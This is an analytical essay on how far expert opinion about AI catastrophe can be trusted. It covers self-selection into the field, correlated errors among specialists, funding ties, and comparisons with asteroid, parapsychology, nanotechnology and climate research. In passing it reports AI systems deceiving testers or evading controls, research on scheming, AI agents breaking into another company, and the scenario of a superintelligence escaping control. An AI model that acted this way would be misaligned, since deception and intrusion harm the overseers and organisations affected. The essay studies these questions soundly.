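But the experiment does not show that the specialists were worried before they studied the risk. The concerned participants already knew the subject well, and the arguments may have persuaded them years earlier. The organizers also chose skeptics with firm, well-argued views, who are probably among the hardest people to persuade. Anyone a few books could convince might already have changed their mind, and so would not have counted as a skeptic.

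A consistent skeptic should also expect their estimate to change only a little. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore see at most a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. The skeptics' slight movement doesn't prove that they were stubborn. With only 11 people on each side, a single persuasive conversation could have changed the result.

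### Every field selects its members

Specialists can reply that people don't choose careers at random. Climate science attracts people who care about the climate, and people don't usually ignore climate scientists for that reason. Self-selection also shapes the skeptics' professions. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that students see philosophy as hostile to religion, so believers go elsewhere and the remaining atheists set the curriculum for the next students. Similarly, someone who fears AI may refuse to build it. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the average level of worry among its staff fell very slightly without anyone changing their mind.

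This objection is right that self-selection alone doesn't disqualify anyone. But self-selection matters more in some fields than in others, partly because most people choose a field out of interest in its subject, without already holding a particular conclusion. A student can become a seismologist without believing that an earthquake will soon destroy her city, whereas many people enter AI safety because they already think a catastrophe is likely.

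In the imaginary field, with the same unequal recruitment as before, the likelihood ratio for one worried specialist also depends heavily on the share of mistaken members who come to the right view through study.

| Mistaken members whom study corrects | Ratio if people who stop worrying stay | Ratio if they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 12 | 3.2 |

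If 90% of specialists follow the evidence to the right answer and none leave the field, one worried specialist should raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to 57%, even though worried people were 40 times as likely to join. Climate scientists are presumably near the bottom of the table on questions they can check against measurements. AI-risk specialists may be there too when they say that a model deceived its testers, because other researchers can repeat the test. No comparable test can correct them on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, so how they were recruited matters far more on that question.

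### Counting the people who leave

None of the AI surveys tracked people as they entered and left the field. Clarke's survey came closest, by asking specialists how their opinions had changed since they entered. But it went to people working in the field, so it probably missed anyone who had lost interest in the danger and left.

A better study would survey people when they apply for fellowships, doctoral programs and jobs in AI safety, before the work can influence them. Each applicant would give a separate estimate for each of the four parts of the risk claim, and do so again every year for at least five years, wherever they then work. The field has been gaining a few hundred full-time workers a year, which is enough to study. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a good comparison group, because they probably started out about as worried but would usually spend less time on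 the subject afterward. Bourget and Chalmers showed that long-term tracking of opinions is practical by collecting data on how philosophers' views changed between 2009 and 2020.

If most specialists kept the risk estimates they arrived with, their opinion would mainly reflect who chose to enter the field. If many worried entrants calmed down and left, the field's current membership would exaggerate how convincing the arguments are to people who study them. The most informative entrants would be those who came for another reason, such as an interest in how neural networks work. There are now many of them, because most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside the old community. If these people became worried much more often than worried entrants became calm, that would be good evidence that studying the risk persuades people.

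An experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could choose AI scientists at random and pay half of them to spend 80 hours studying the arguments, with each side of the debate choosing half of the reading. This would measure how studying the arguments affects the views of people who had not sought them out, which the 2023 project could not do because its organizers picked participants for their opinions. It would not prove that the people who changed their minds had moved closer to the truth, since people can be persuaded by wrong arguments.

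The 22 participants from 2023 are also worth questioning again. The skeptics among them said then that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would influence them more than theory. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so the skeptics' current estimates would show whether that was true.

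## How much agreement within a small group is worth

Studying the risk may persuade people, but specialists mostly study it together. They read the same books, live in a few cities and test their arguments on one another, so one person's mistake can spread to the rest.

### Why 59 opinions may count as two

Statisticians can calculate how much shared mistakes reduce the value of many opinions. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, all of them are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have the same correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their answers is then as reliable as the average of this many fully independent answers:

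n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of opinions. The formula works because each person's error is partly shared by everyone and partly personal. Averaging tends to cancel out the personal errors, but the shared error stays the same size however many people answer.

Fifty-nine safety leaders answered the survey of February 2026. They count as 59 / 6.8, or about 8.7 independent people, if the correlation r between their errors is 0.1, and as 59 / 30, or about 2, if it is 0.5. The effective number of independent people can't exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 it is at most 2, however many people answer. Asking another 59 leaders would then add less than 0.02 to the effective number, while asking one equally accurate person whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would add 1.

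Nobody knows r for AI risk, so these figures are only illustrations. To measure it, researchers would need the same people's answers to many similar questions whose correct answers are known, and there are no such questions about extinction. The formula's other assumptions are also too simple. Some specialists must be more accurate than others, and two colleagues at MIRI probably share more errors than a MIRI researcher and an economist do.

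The leaders' answers range from 5% to 95%, but that range reflects only their personal errors. An assumption common to the whole field could have raised everyone's estimate and left the answers just as far apart, so the wide range doesn't show that r is low. Agreement by itself doesn't show that r is high, either. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions independently, and are each right five times in six, will agree 72% of the time because both are usually right.

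### Followers who check

Goldman's warning about a guru and his followers has a mathematical basis, which he sets out in *Experts* (2001). An outsider who learns that one expert, X, believes a claim should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio of that belief. If a second expert, Y, agrees, she should multiply them again by

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

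A blind follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. Someone who adopts 80% of X's opinions, whether they are true or false, has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.8, which is also 1, so their agreement adds nothing either. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector." If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is 2, and Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right.

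Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add to the evidence for a belief. The second expert can reach the belief separately, for example through a different experiment, or can listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. A layperson can't assume that experts have done this, because people in one field often take their views from the same person. So a small group whose members think independently can be better evidence than a large one whose members don't. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

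The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that philosophers had been too quick to dismiss opinions that depend on other opinions. Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* that Lackey distinguishes followers who merely parrot a source from followers who use their own judgment. The second kind assess whether the source is reliable, watch for contrary evidence and compare what they hear with what they already know. Lackey thinks their agreement adds support even though their belief came from someone else.

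Barnett accepts that such followers often add something, but he attributes this to the chance that they might have disagreed. In one of his examples, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam and then checks it. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. If they still agree after his check, the chance that the answer is right rises from 83% to 91%. Agreement from a friend who was as good as Beth and worked alone would have raised it to 96%. But if Chad never changes an answer he has copied, his agreement adds nothing, however carefully he checks it.

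People can also depend on one another in this sense without any contact. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same rule, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. When they all call a chicken male, an outsider should be 90% confident that it is, the same as if only one of them had spoken. Some people suspect that somebody organized the support for Coxon's warning. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, think nobody did. But on Barnett's account, even unorganized support is little new evidence about AI if anyone who knew the community could have predicted what its members would say.

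Some evidence suggests that specialists do check what they accept. Clarke's survey, for example, found doubts among them about Bostrom's best-known scenario, and the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked specialists to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. But rejecting one scenario is easier than rejecting the idea that the whole subject is urgent, because the field's funding and many of its friendships depend on that idea.

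### Bubbles, echo chambers and islands

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways in which a group can lose touch with other opinions. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear outside voices, often because their friends and colleagues happen to think alike. In an echo chamber, they hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. A good counterargument can change minds in a bubble, but it may strengthen the beliefs of people in an echo chamber, who have heard in advance that outsiders are ignorant or dishonest and can take the criticism as confirmation.

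AI safety has some features of a bubble. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. Narayanan and Kapoor see the whole AI field, including its critics, as a bubble. They write that people in AI vastly overestimate how much the public cares about it, whereas in Gallup polls about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important issue.

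The evidence for an echo chamber is weaker. Specialists spent eight weeks in discussion with skeptics in 2023, and Alexander answers Pinker at length. But specialists also complain that critics haven't engaged with the arguments, and that complaint can become a way to dismiss anyone who disagrees. Some academics distrust the specialists, too. Krueger has written that some established academics consider people on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers post, extremely confident and ignorant. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

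Nguyen also writes about "cognitive islands," fields in which only an expert can recognize another expert. Moral and aesthetic judgment may be islands, but car repair isn't, because a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts. A beginner on an island has to choose a teacher using the same judgment she hopes to improve. If her judgment is poor, she may choose a poor teacher and become worse at choosing the next one, even if everyone involved is honest.

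Outsiders can check research on present AI models by seeing whether a second laboratory gets the same result, but claims about controlling a superintelligence are much harder for them to check. On the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, experts also choose other experts. Transformer reports that applicants must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This may keep out a lot of nonsense, but it also lets current members decide what counts as good work.

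### When consensus is a sign of knowledge

A group can agree because its members know something, or because they share a bias, want to please one another or were lucky. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. The members must have shared standards, so that they mean the same things by their words and accept the same kinds of evidence. Their evidence must be varied, with different methods leading to the same conclusion. The members must also be diverse enough that no single interest or background can account for the agreement.

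Specialists only partly share standards. The leaders surveyed in February 2026 understood "disempowerment" differently, so even a narrow range of answers would not have shown that they agreed. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. To collect the field's papers, they had to supplement an earlier collection with work from individual researchers and a list of 35 laboratories.

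Many safety papers appear at general machine-learning conferences, where other researchers review them, but much of the work comes out first as preprints or forum posts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world." Peer review in computer science also has serious problems, such as reviewers who leave the job to ChatGPT. Specialists who skip peer review therefore lose less than they would in a field where it worked well, but they still lose the criticism of strangers.

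Specialists' evidence is varied on some questions and thin on others. Stress tests, studies of what happens inside models and real incidents all suggest that present systems sometimes deceive people or evade controls. Even there, one group of researchers sees a danger of confirmation bias. In a paper that Transformer quotes, they cite studies of language in apes 50 years ago as a warning for research on "scheming" by AI systems. They write that most of the papers on scheming come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They take the risk seriously and want more rigorous tests of it. Specialists have only arguments, analogies and extrapolation from present models to support the claim that people will lose control of a superintelligence.

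### What studies of the community found

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, analyzed four activities through which the AI safety community maintains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their account, building the community and doing the research reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, get career advice from the same circle, take a job at an AI company and then read the circle's forum to decide what to work on.

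The study describes how shared errors could spread, but it can't show how large they are. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so readers can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than a field like economics, whose students also meet their future colleagues and absorb their assumptions early. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described people at the edges of the community who didn't share its beliefs. Some wore effective altruism merchandise but told her that they liked the community and disagreed with some of the ideas. Others were computer science professors who had accepted effective altruism funding as an ordinary grant, without looking into the aims behind it.

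Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. (AI ethics is mainly about present harms, such as biased decisions.) They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to subject, the share would have been about half.

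That figure probably exaggerates the divide. The percentages for the two groups add up to 83.1% only if the calculation leaves out the 51% of researchers who had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the groups, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, that share was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people publish with many others.

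Co-authorship is also an imperfect measure of insularity, because people can read and trust colleagues they never write with. The study left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the debate about catastrophe happens, so it may have missed the most closed part of the community.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Since the two groups seldom work together and start from different assumptions, their agreement that governance is weak is worth more than the same number of opinions from either group alone. They don't share a view about extinction. Ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

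Money connects the safety community more closely than co-authorship does. Transformer reports that most organizations in the field rely on donors who worry about the risks of AI, because government agencies fund little alignment research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. The same group of donors funds training programs for new researchers. METR, which tests the leading companies' models, has a founder and several researchers who came from those companies, and has hired people from Coefficient Giving. Many specialists in the San Francisco area also have close friends or partners at the AI companies.

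All of this makes a correlation near zero very unlikely. If one funder overestimates a particular danger, many of the people who might point this out depend on its grants. None of this proves that anyone's judgment is wrong, and much of it was hard to avoid in a field that was tiny until recently.

### People who came from outside

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best counterexamples. Both spent decades developing AI before they publicly warned about it, and no one could have been sure from their careers that they would. On Barnett's account, this makes their opinions more informative than those of two more people from the safety community. Hinton also gave a reason from his own field. He said in 2023 that he used to think AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and that the latest systems had changed his mind.

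Any count of outsiders who became worried should also include those who didn't. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Hinton is also more independent in some statements than in others. His view of how fast AI is improving rests on his own work, but when he told *Newsnight* that 10% was "not unreasonable," he was responding to a number that Hubinger had already made public.

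The specialists' leaders give very different estimates of the risk, which is good evidence that the group isn't a guru with followers. The community isn't enforcing a doctrine about the size of the risk, but it may still enforce one about the importance of the subject, since someone who answered 0.01% would probably not have been at the meeting.

The field's growth helps less than it seems to. If the correlation between specialists' errors is 0.1, the increase from 400 specialists in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 raised the effective number of independent opinions only from 9.8 to 9.9. Growth matters when newcomers make different mistakes from existing specialists. Most new safety papers come from outside the old community, which is encouraging. But applications to MATS, a training program that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and beginners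 who learn from the same mentors may learn the same errors.

### Critics and companies

The critics of AI safety are insular too. In Roytburg and Miller's data, safety researchers stayed within their group in 73.5% of collaborations and ethics researchers in 68.2%, a small difference. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of First Monday on AI and power. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had found the papers too negative about the community or too ready to generalize about people. He called the new process "supportive peer review." If AI-risk specialists had handled criticism this way, Ahmed and colleagues could have cited it as an example of insularity.

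Metcalf also called the hope that AI will carry humanity beyond biology "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong." People in an echo chamber talk like this, though so do people tired of answering a bad argument. The critics do know what they are rejecting. Émile Torres, who contributed another paper to the issue, spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety.

Skeptics in general are a more scattered group. Pinker, Fraser and Guerrero-Saade work in different fields and apparently reached their doubts separately. That should make their errors less correlated, but may not make them independent. The skeptics in the 2023 project mostly relied on the same assumption, that the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption fails for AI, they will all be wrong together, like Barnett's chicken experts when their rule gives the wrong answer for a bird.

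Employees of a single AI company have even more in common, including an employer that decides what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications in papers and blog posts and commented mostly on appearances. He said the review affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on work that the company may never release. A former OpenAI researcher also described a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Under such a policy, ten reassuring papers from one company could be little stronger evidence than one, even if every author was honest.

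### Who gains from which opinion

People can be sincere and still lean toward the conclusion that suits them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He is more concerned about bias that affects a whole field, because the other experts a layperson might consult would have it too. A shared interest pushes a group's errors in the same direction, so it also lowers the effective number of opinions.

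Some people think the warnings about AI are marketing. Transformer describes how this could work. A company's leaders say powerful AI could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it before somebody worse does. The description fits executives who warn about the technology and keep developing it. But Big Technology argues that the latest warnings have been terrible marketing. Politicians have used them to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations and are preparing to sell shares to the public.

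The reply is convincing for Coxon, who quit, and for Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. It is less convincing for executives' earlier, vaguer warnings, made when a pause was unlikely. A warning may also be true even if it serves as an advertisement.

The opposite suspicion is that company staff play the risk down, because they own shares and have to get their papers past company reviewers, like those at OpenAI. But Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly under their own names while still working at Anthropic. We can't tell from their example how many others stay silent. Staff may also find it easier to warn about AI at a company that has built its reputation on safety.

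Safety groups have a financial interest in alarm, because an organization that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if it concluded that the danger was negligible. Goldman warned that researchers competing for funds may exaggerate how strong their evidence is. The usual reply is that early specialists took up the problem when it offered little pay or prestige, and that many could have earned far more by building AI. This is a good answer for those early specialists but a weaker one for people who join now, when the field offers salaries and careers.

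Donors can also bias a field without changing anyone's mind, by paying worried people to do research and not paying calm ones. There is no similar fund for people who want to spend years testing whether the danger is exaggerated. Still, the money doesn't prevent all criticism. Transformer criticized the field for depending on a few donors, and disclosed in the same article that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

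A layperson can't decide whom to believe from motives alone, and does better to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. When a safety group announces that a frightening result did not hold up, or a company admits that its own agents attacked another firm, it is not saying what its funders or shareholders would most like to hear.

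## How earlier small fields turned out

Asteroid research, parapsychology, molecular nanotechnology and climate science all began with a few committed people and had very different outcomes. The astronomers who first warned about asteroid impacts were few and knew one another, and some of them wanted money for telescopes, but they were right. Being few and closely connected therefore doesn't show that AI-risk specialists are wrong, though other small groups with startling claims did much worse than the astronomers.

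### Asteroid impacts

In 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote that an asteroid a few miles wide could crash into the Earth. Other respected scientists repeated the warning in the next two decades, but hardly anyone followed it up. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) describes how that changed. Chapman is an astronomer who took part in many of the events.

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that a layer of rock in Italy contained far more iridium than expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had struck 65 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs. The next summer NASA held a workshop on whether impacts still threatened people. The participants concluded that there was a small but real risk of an impact that could endanger civilization.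 NASA never released their report because the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work to finish it.

Outsiders were slow to take the danger seriously. In 1988 the organizers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the present hazard, but allowed them a poster after they appealed. The journal Science later declined to send another of their papers to reviewers, and Nature published it in 1994. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who headed NASA's program on near-Earth objects, remembered a "giggle factor" and said the field "practically didn't exist" twenty years earlier.

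People also questioned the group's motives. At a closed meeting at Los Alamos in 1992, weapons scientists proposed using missile-defense technology against asteroids, and journalists suspected them of looking for work after the Cold War. According to one analysis there, small, frequent asteroids were a great danger. Chapman and other astronomers objected that these burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere, and Chapman asked the organizers to take his name off the meeting's report. Exaggerating the danger would have helped the astronomers raise money, so their objection suggests that they were honest.

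By then several kinds of evidence were consistent. Scientists had dated the Moon's craters using lunar rocks, and from those ages worked out how often objects hit the Earth and Moon. Astronomers were finding more asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. In 1991 geologists recognized a huge buried crater in Mexico as the probable site of the impact linked to the dinosaurs' extinction. Chapman writes that the estimates were solid by 1990 and close to those made decades earlier. In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth, visible through a backyard telescope.

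Funding came more slowly. In 1992 a NASA committee proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of six telescopes that would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometer within 25 years. It would have cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. NASA did little about the proposal for years, although by 1998 it had adopted the goal of finding the same share within ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, a British task force found in 2000 that NASA was years behind schedule, largely because it was spending only $2 million a year. NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had found more than 90% of these asteroids. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

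The astronomers won the argument in about three decades, without a fatal impact. They claimed that an object wider than a kilometer hits about once in 100,000 years, or one chance in a thousand per century, and never said that a collision was near. Outsiders could check the parts of that calculation. The astronomers also made mistakes. In March 1998, some of them announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit in 2028, and the correction came a day later.

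### Parapsychology

Parapsychologists study claimed abilities such as telepathy and precognition, the sensing of unpredictable future events. J. B. Rhine led a laboratory for this research at Duke University until Duke ended its affiliation with the program in the 1960s, as Live Science's *Whatever Happened to Parapsychology?* recounts. The Parapsychological Association, founded in 1957, has put its membership at under 250, of whom probably fewer than 30%, or at most about 75 people, are active in the field.

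The group had some official standing and many positive results. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Parapsychological Association (PA)*, the association has been affiliated with the American Association for the Advancement of Science since 1969. The British Psychological Society described a review by the parapsychologist Etzel Cardeña, which cited two analyses of pooled experiments. Both found small but statistically significant signs that people could learn things without their normal senses.

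Bem (2011) gave outsiders something they could easily test. Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, reported nine experiments on precognition in a leading psychology journal. He had kept them simple enough for anyone with a desktop computer to repeat. In the first, people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side at random only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly 53.07% of the time. For 1,560 guesses at even odds, the standard deviation of the success rate is

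√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,560) ≈ 1.27 percentage points

so Bem's result was about 2.4 standard deviations above chance. Luck alone would produce a rate that high roughly once in a hundred experiments.

Other psychologists mostly failed to repeat Bem's findings. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an online record of replications, lists seven failed attempts and one with mixed results. But Bem and his colleagues pooled a different set of studies and still found an effect. Each side could say that the other's experiments were biased or badly run.

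Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to remove that excuse. Before the study began, 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it agreed on the design. Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, and the data went to a public website in real time. Participants made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures, and 49.89% were correct. The standard deviation for that many guesses is 0.26 percentage points, so the result is consistent with chance and about 12 standard deviations below Bem's figure.

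*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three more replications with 26,483 people. In the second, participants scored 49.65%, slightly worse than chance, which would happen by luck in about one in 77 studies. In the third and largest, participants scored 50.07%. Walleczek and colleagues think the second result was more plausibly a flaw or an accident than a psychic effect.

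Kekecs reports in *Transparent Psi Project* that there is still debate over whether the test was definitive. The panel had discussed ideas such as "psi fatigue" beforehand, which a determined believer can use to explain any failure.

Researchers had by then tested psychic claims in laboratories for more than a century. If the skeptics are right, selective publication and flexible analysis filled a whole field with positive results about something that doesn't exist. Bem's paper persuaded few scientists, but, as *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* explains, it made many distrust psychology's ordinary methods, because he had used them. This example is a reason to be cautious about counting a small field's published papers as evidence for its claims.

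### Molecular nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler imagined "molecular assemblers," tiny devices that could build almost anything by placing molecules precisely. Some could also copy themselves. He thought assemblers would bring enormous wealth, but wrote that they and thinking machines threatened "people and ... life on Earth." Popular accounts called the worst case "grey goo," a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the environment. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies, and published a technical defense of his ideas in 1992.

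Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had taken up nanotechnology after reading Drexler's book. Smalley argued that an assembler's mechanical fingers would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. He also worried that talk of danger would make the field lose public support. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men.

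Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would position reactive molecules mechanically and, like the enzymes and ribosomes in living cells, wouldn't need fingers. Smalley took this to mean that an assembler would use something like enzymes, and answered that the known ones work in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said he meant a kind of miniature factory with conveyors and positioning devices, not living cells, and that controlling where molecules meet would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work this way.

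Neither man could point to an experiment that the other had to accept. In a later letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler claimed that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's argument about water. Although nobody had built an assembler, The New Atlantis (2004) wrote, perhaps correctly, that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since his technical work appeared.

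Official bodies sided with Smalley in practice. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported on a workshop where many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a full report that discussed grey goo only in an appendix. They had heard no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research*, they directed regulators to more pressing concerns. Companies were already putting nanoparticles into products, and the two bodies wanted regulators to treat these particles as new substances that needed testing.

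Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council provided one in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems would work. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) took a similar middle position, describing the grey goo scenario as probably wrong but great benefits from "radical nanotechnology" as something to hope for. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, no one has built a general-purpose assembler or proved that one can't be built. The Royal Society was right about what regulators needed to do in 2004, but that doesn't show Smalley was right about the chemistry.

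### Climate science

In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, told the Royal Meteorological Society that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the world. The meteorologists were doubtful. Twenty years later Charles David Keeling began regularly measuring the gas on a Hawaiian volcano, and the measured level has risen every year since.

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. A brighter sun would have warmed both, so measurements could have proved their calculation wrong. Balloon and satellite measurements later matched it. In 1995, 57 years after Callendar's talk, the United Nations' climate panel said that the evidence pointed to a human influence on the climate.

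Climate specialists agree more than other Earth scientists do that human activity is warming the planet. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked 3,146 Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes, including 75 of the 77 climatologists who published mostly on climate change (97%) but only 47% of economic geologists. Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, surveyed 2,780 Earth scientists and found that 91% agreed that people are causing most of the warming. Agreement was 98.7% among 153 confirmed climate experts and 100% among those who had published at least twenty papers on climate change in five years.

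That pattern alone cannot show that the specialists are right, since philosophers of religion also believe in God more often than their colleagues do. The better reason to trust climatologists is that doubters could check the data. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, distrusted the temperature records and formed a team to recalculate them, partly with money from a foundation linked to the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch. The team found about the same warming as other groups had, and in 2012 Muller wrote that people had caused almost all of it.

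Doran and Zimmerman asked only about warming and its cause. A climatologist who answers yes may still have no special knowledge of how many people will die or how governments will respond. AI-risk specialists have to answer both kinds of question to support a claim about catastrophe.

### What separated them

Neither the number of researchers nor early ridicule explains the outcomes. Doran and Zimmerman's most specialized group had 77 members, about the same as the number of active members in the Parapsychological Association, though the group was only a sample of a larger field. Editors and colleagues dismissed the asteroid researchers too. The comparison below is more useful.

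| | Asteroids | Parapsychology | Nanotechnology | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders repeat the key measurements? | Yes | Yes, and the effect disappeared | There were none | Yes |
| Could a prediction fail? | Yes | Yes, and Bem's did | Not by any set date | Yes |
| Did neighboring sciences come to rely on the results? | Yes, in geology and the study of extinctions | No | Not on assemblers | Yes, from oceanography to farming |
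| Did critics publish and get answers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long did it take? | About 30 years from 1980 | 12 years from Bem's paper to the largest joint test with skeptics | Unsettled after 40 years | Nearly 60 years from 1938 |

The fourth row is the same for every field. Drexler and Smalley argued in the same magazine without resolving anything. Parapsychologists cooperated with their critics better than most scientists do, and learned that their best-known effect probably did not exist. Open criticism seems to help mainly when there is something both sides can measure.

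When scientists in neighboring fields rely on a result, their reliance is valuable evidence because their own work suffers if the result is wrong. A geologist who dates rocks by an impact layer, for example, will notice if the layer is in the wrong place. Such reliance is also a practical form of Miller's condition that evidence should come from different methods. But it takes decades to develop, so its absence in a young field means little.

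### How AI risk compares

Forecasts of the pace of AI (A) meet these criteria fairly well, at least over a few years, because people can check them against each new model. Specialists have sometimes been publicly wrong about when AI would gain a capability, as Yudkowsky was. A ten-year forecast is harder to check, though people can watch whether the trend behind it continues.

The marks divide the specialists' claims about whether developers can control AI (B) into two groups. Outside institutes can repeat a company's tests of current models, much as outsiders could check the measurements in the asteroid and climate disputes. But the institutes need the company to give them access to the model, and it can later withdraw that access, whereas anyone could observe Jupiter without NASA's permission.

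Repeatable tests can also mislead if researchers publish only the striking results. Parapsychology had thousands of data points and a small community that expected to find something. Some critics say research on scheming by AI has a similar community. The remedy Kekecs and colleagues used would suit this research well. Specialists and skeptics could agree beforehand on what counts as deception and how many trials to run, then publish every transcript, including those that show no deception.

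The claim that a future superintelligence would escape human control is closer to Drexler's claims about assemblers. It rests on general principles and analogies with existing systems, and no one can yet build a superintelligence. A critic can reject a step in the argument and a specialist can defend it, as Smalley and Drexler did about chemical reactions, but no experiment has settled the disagreement.

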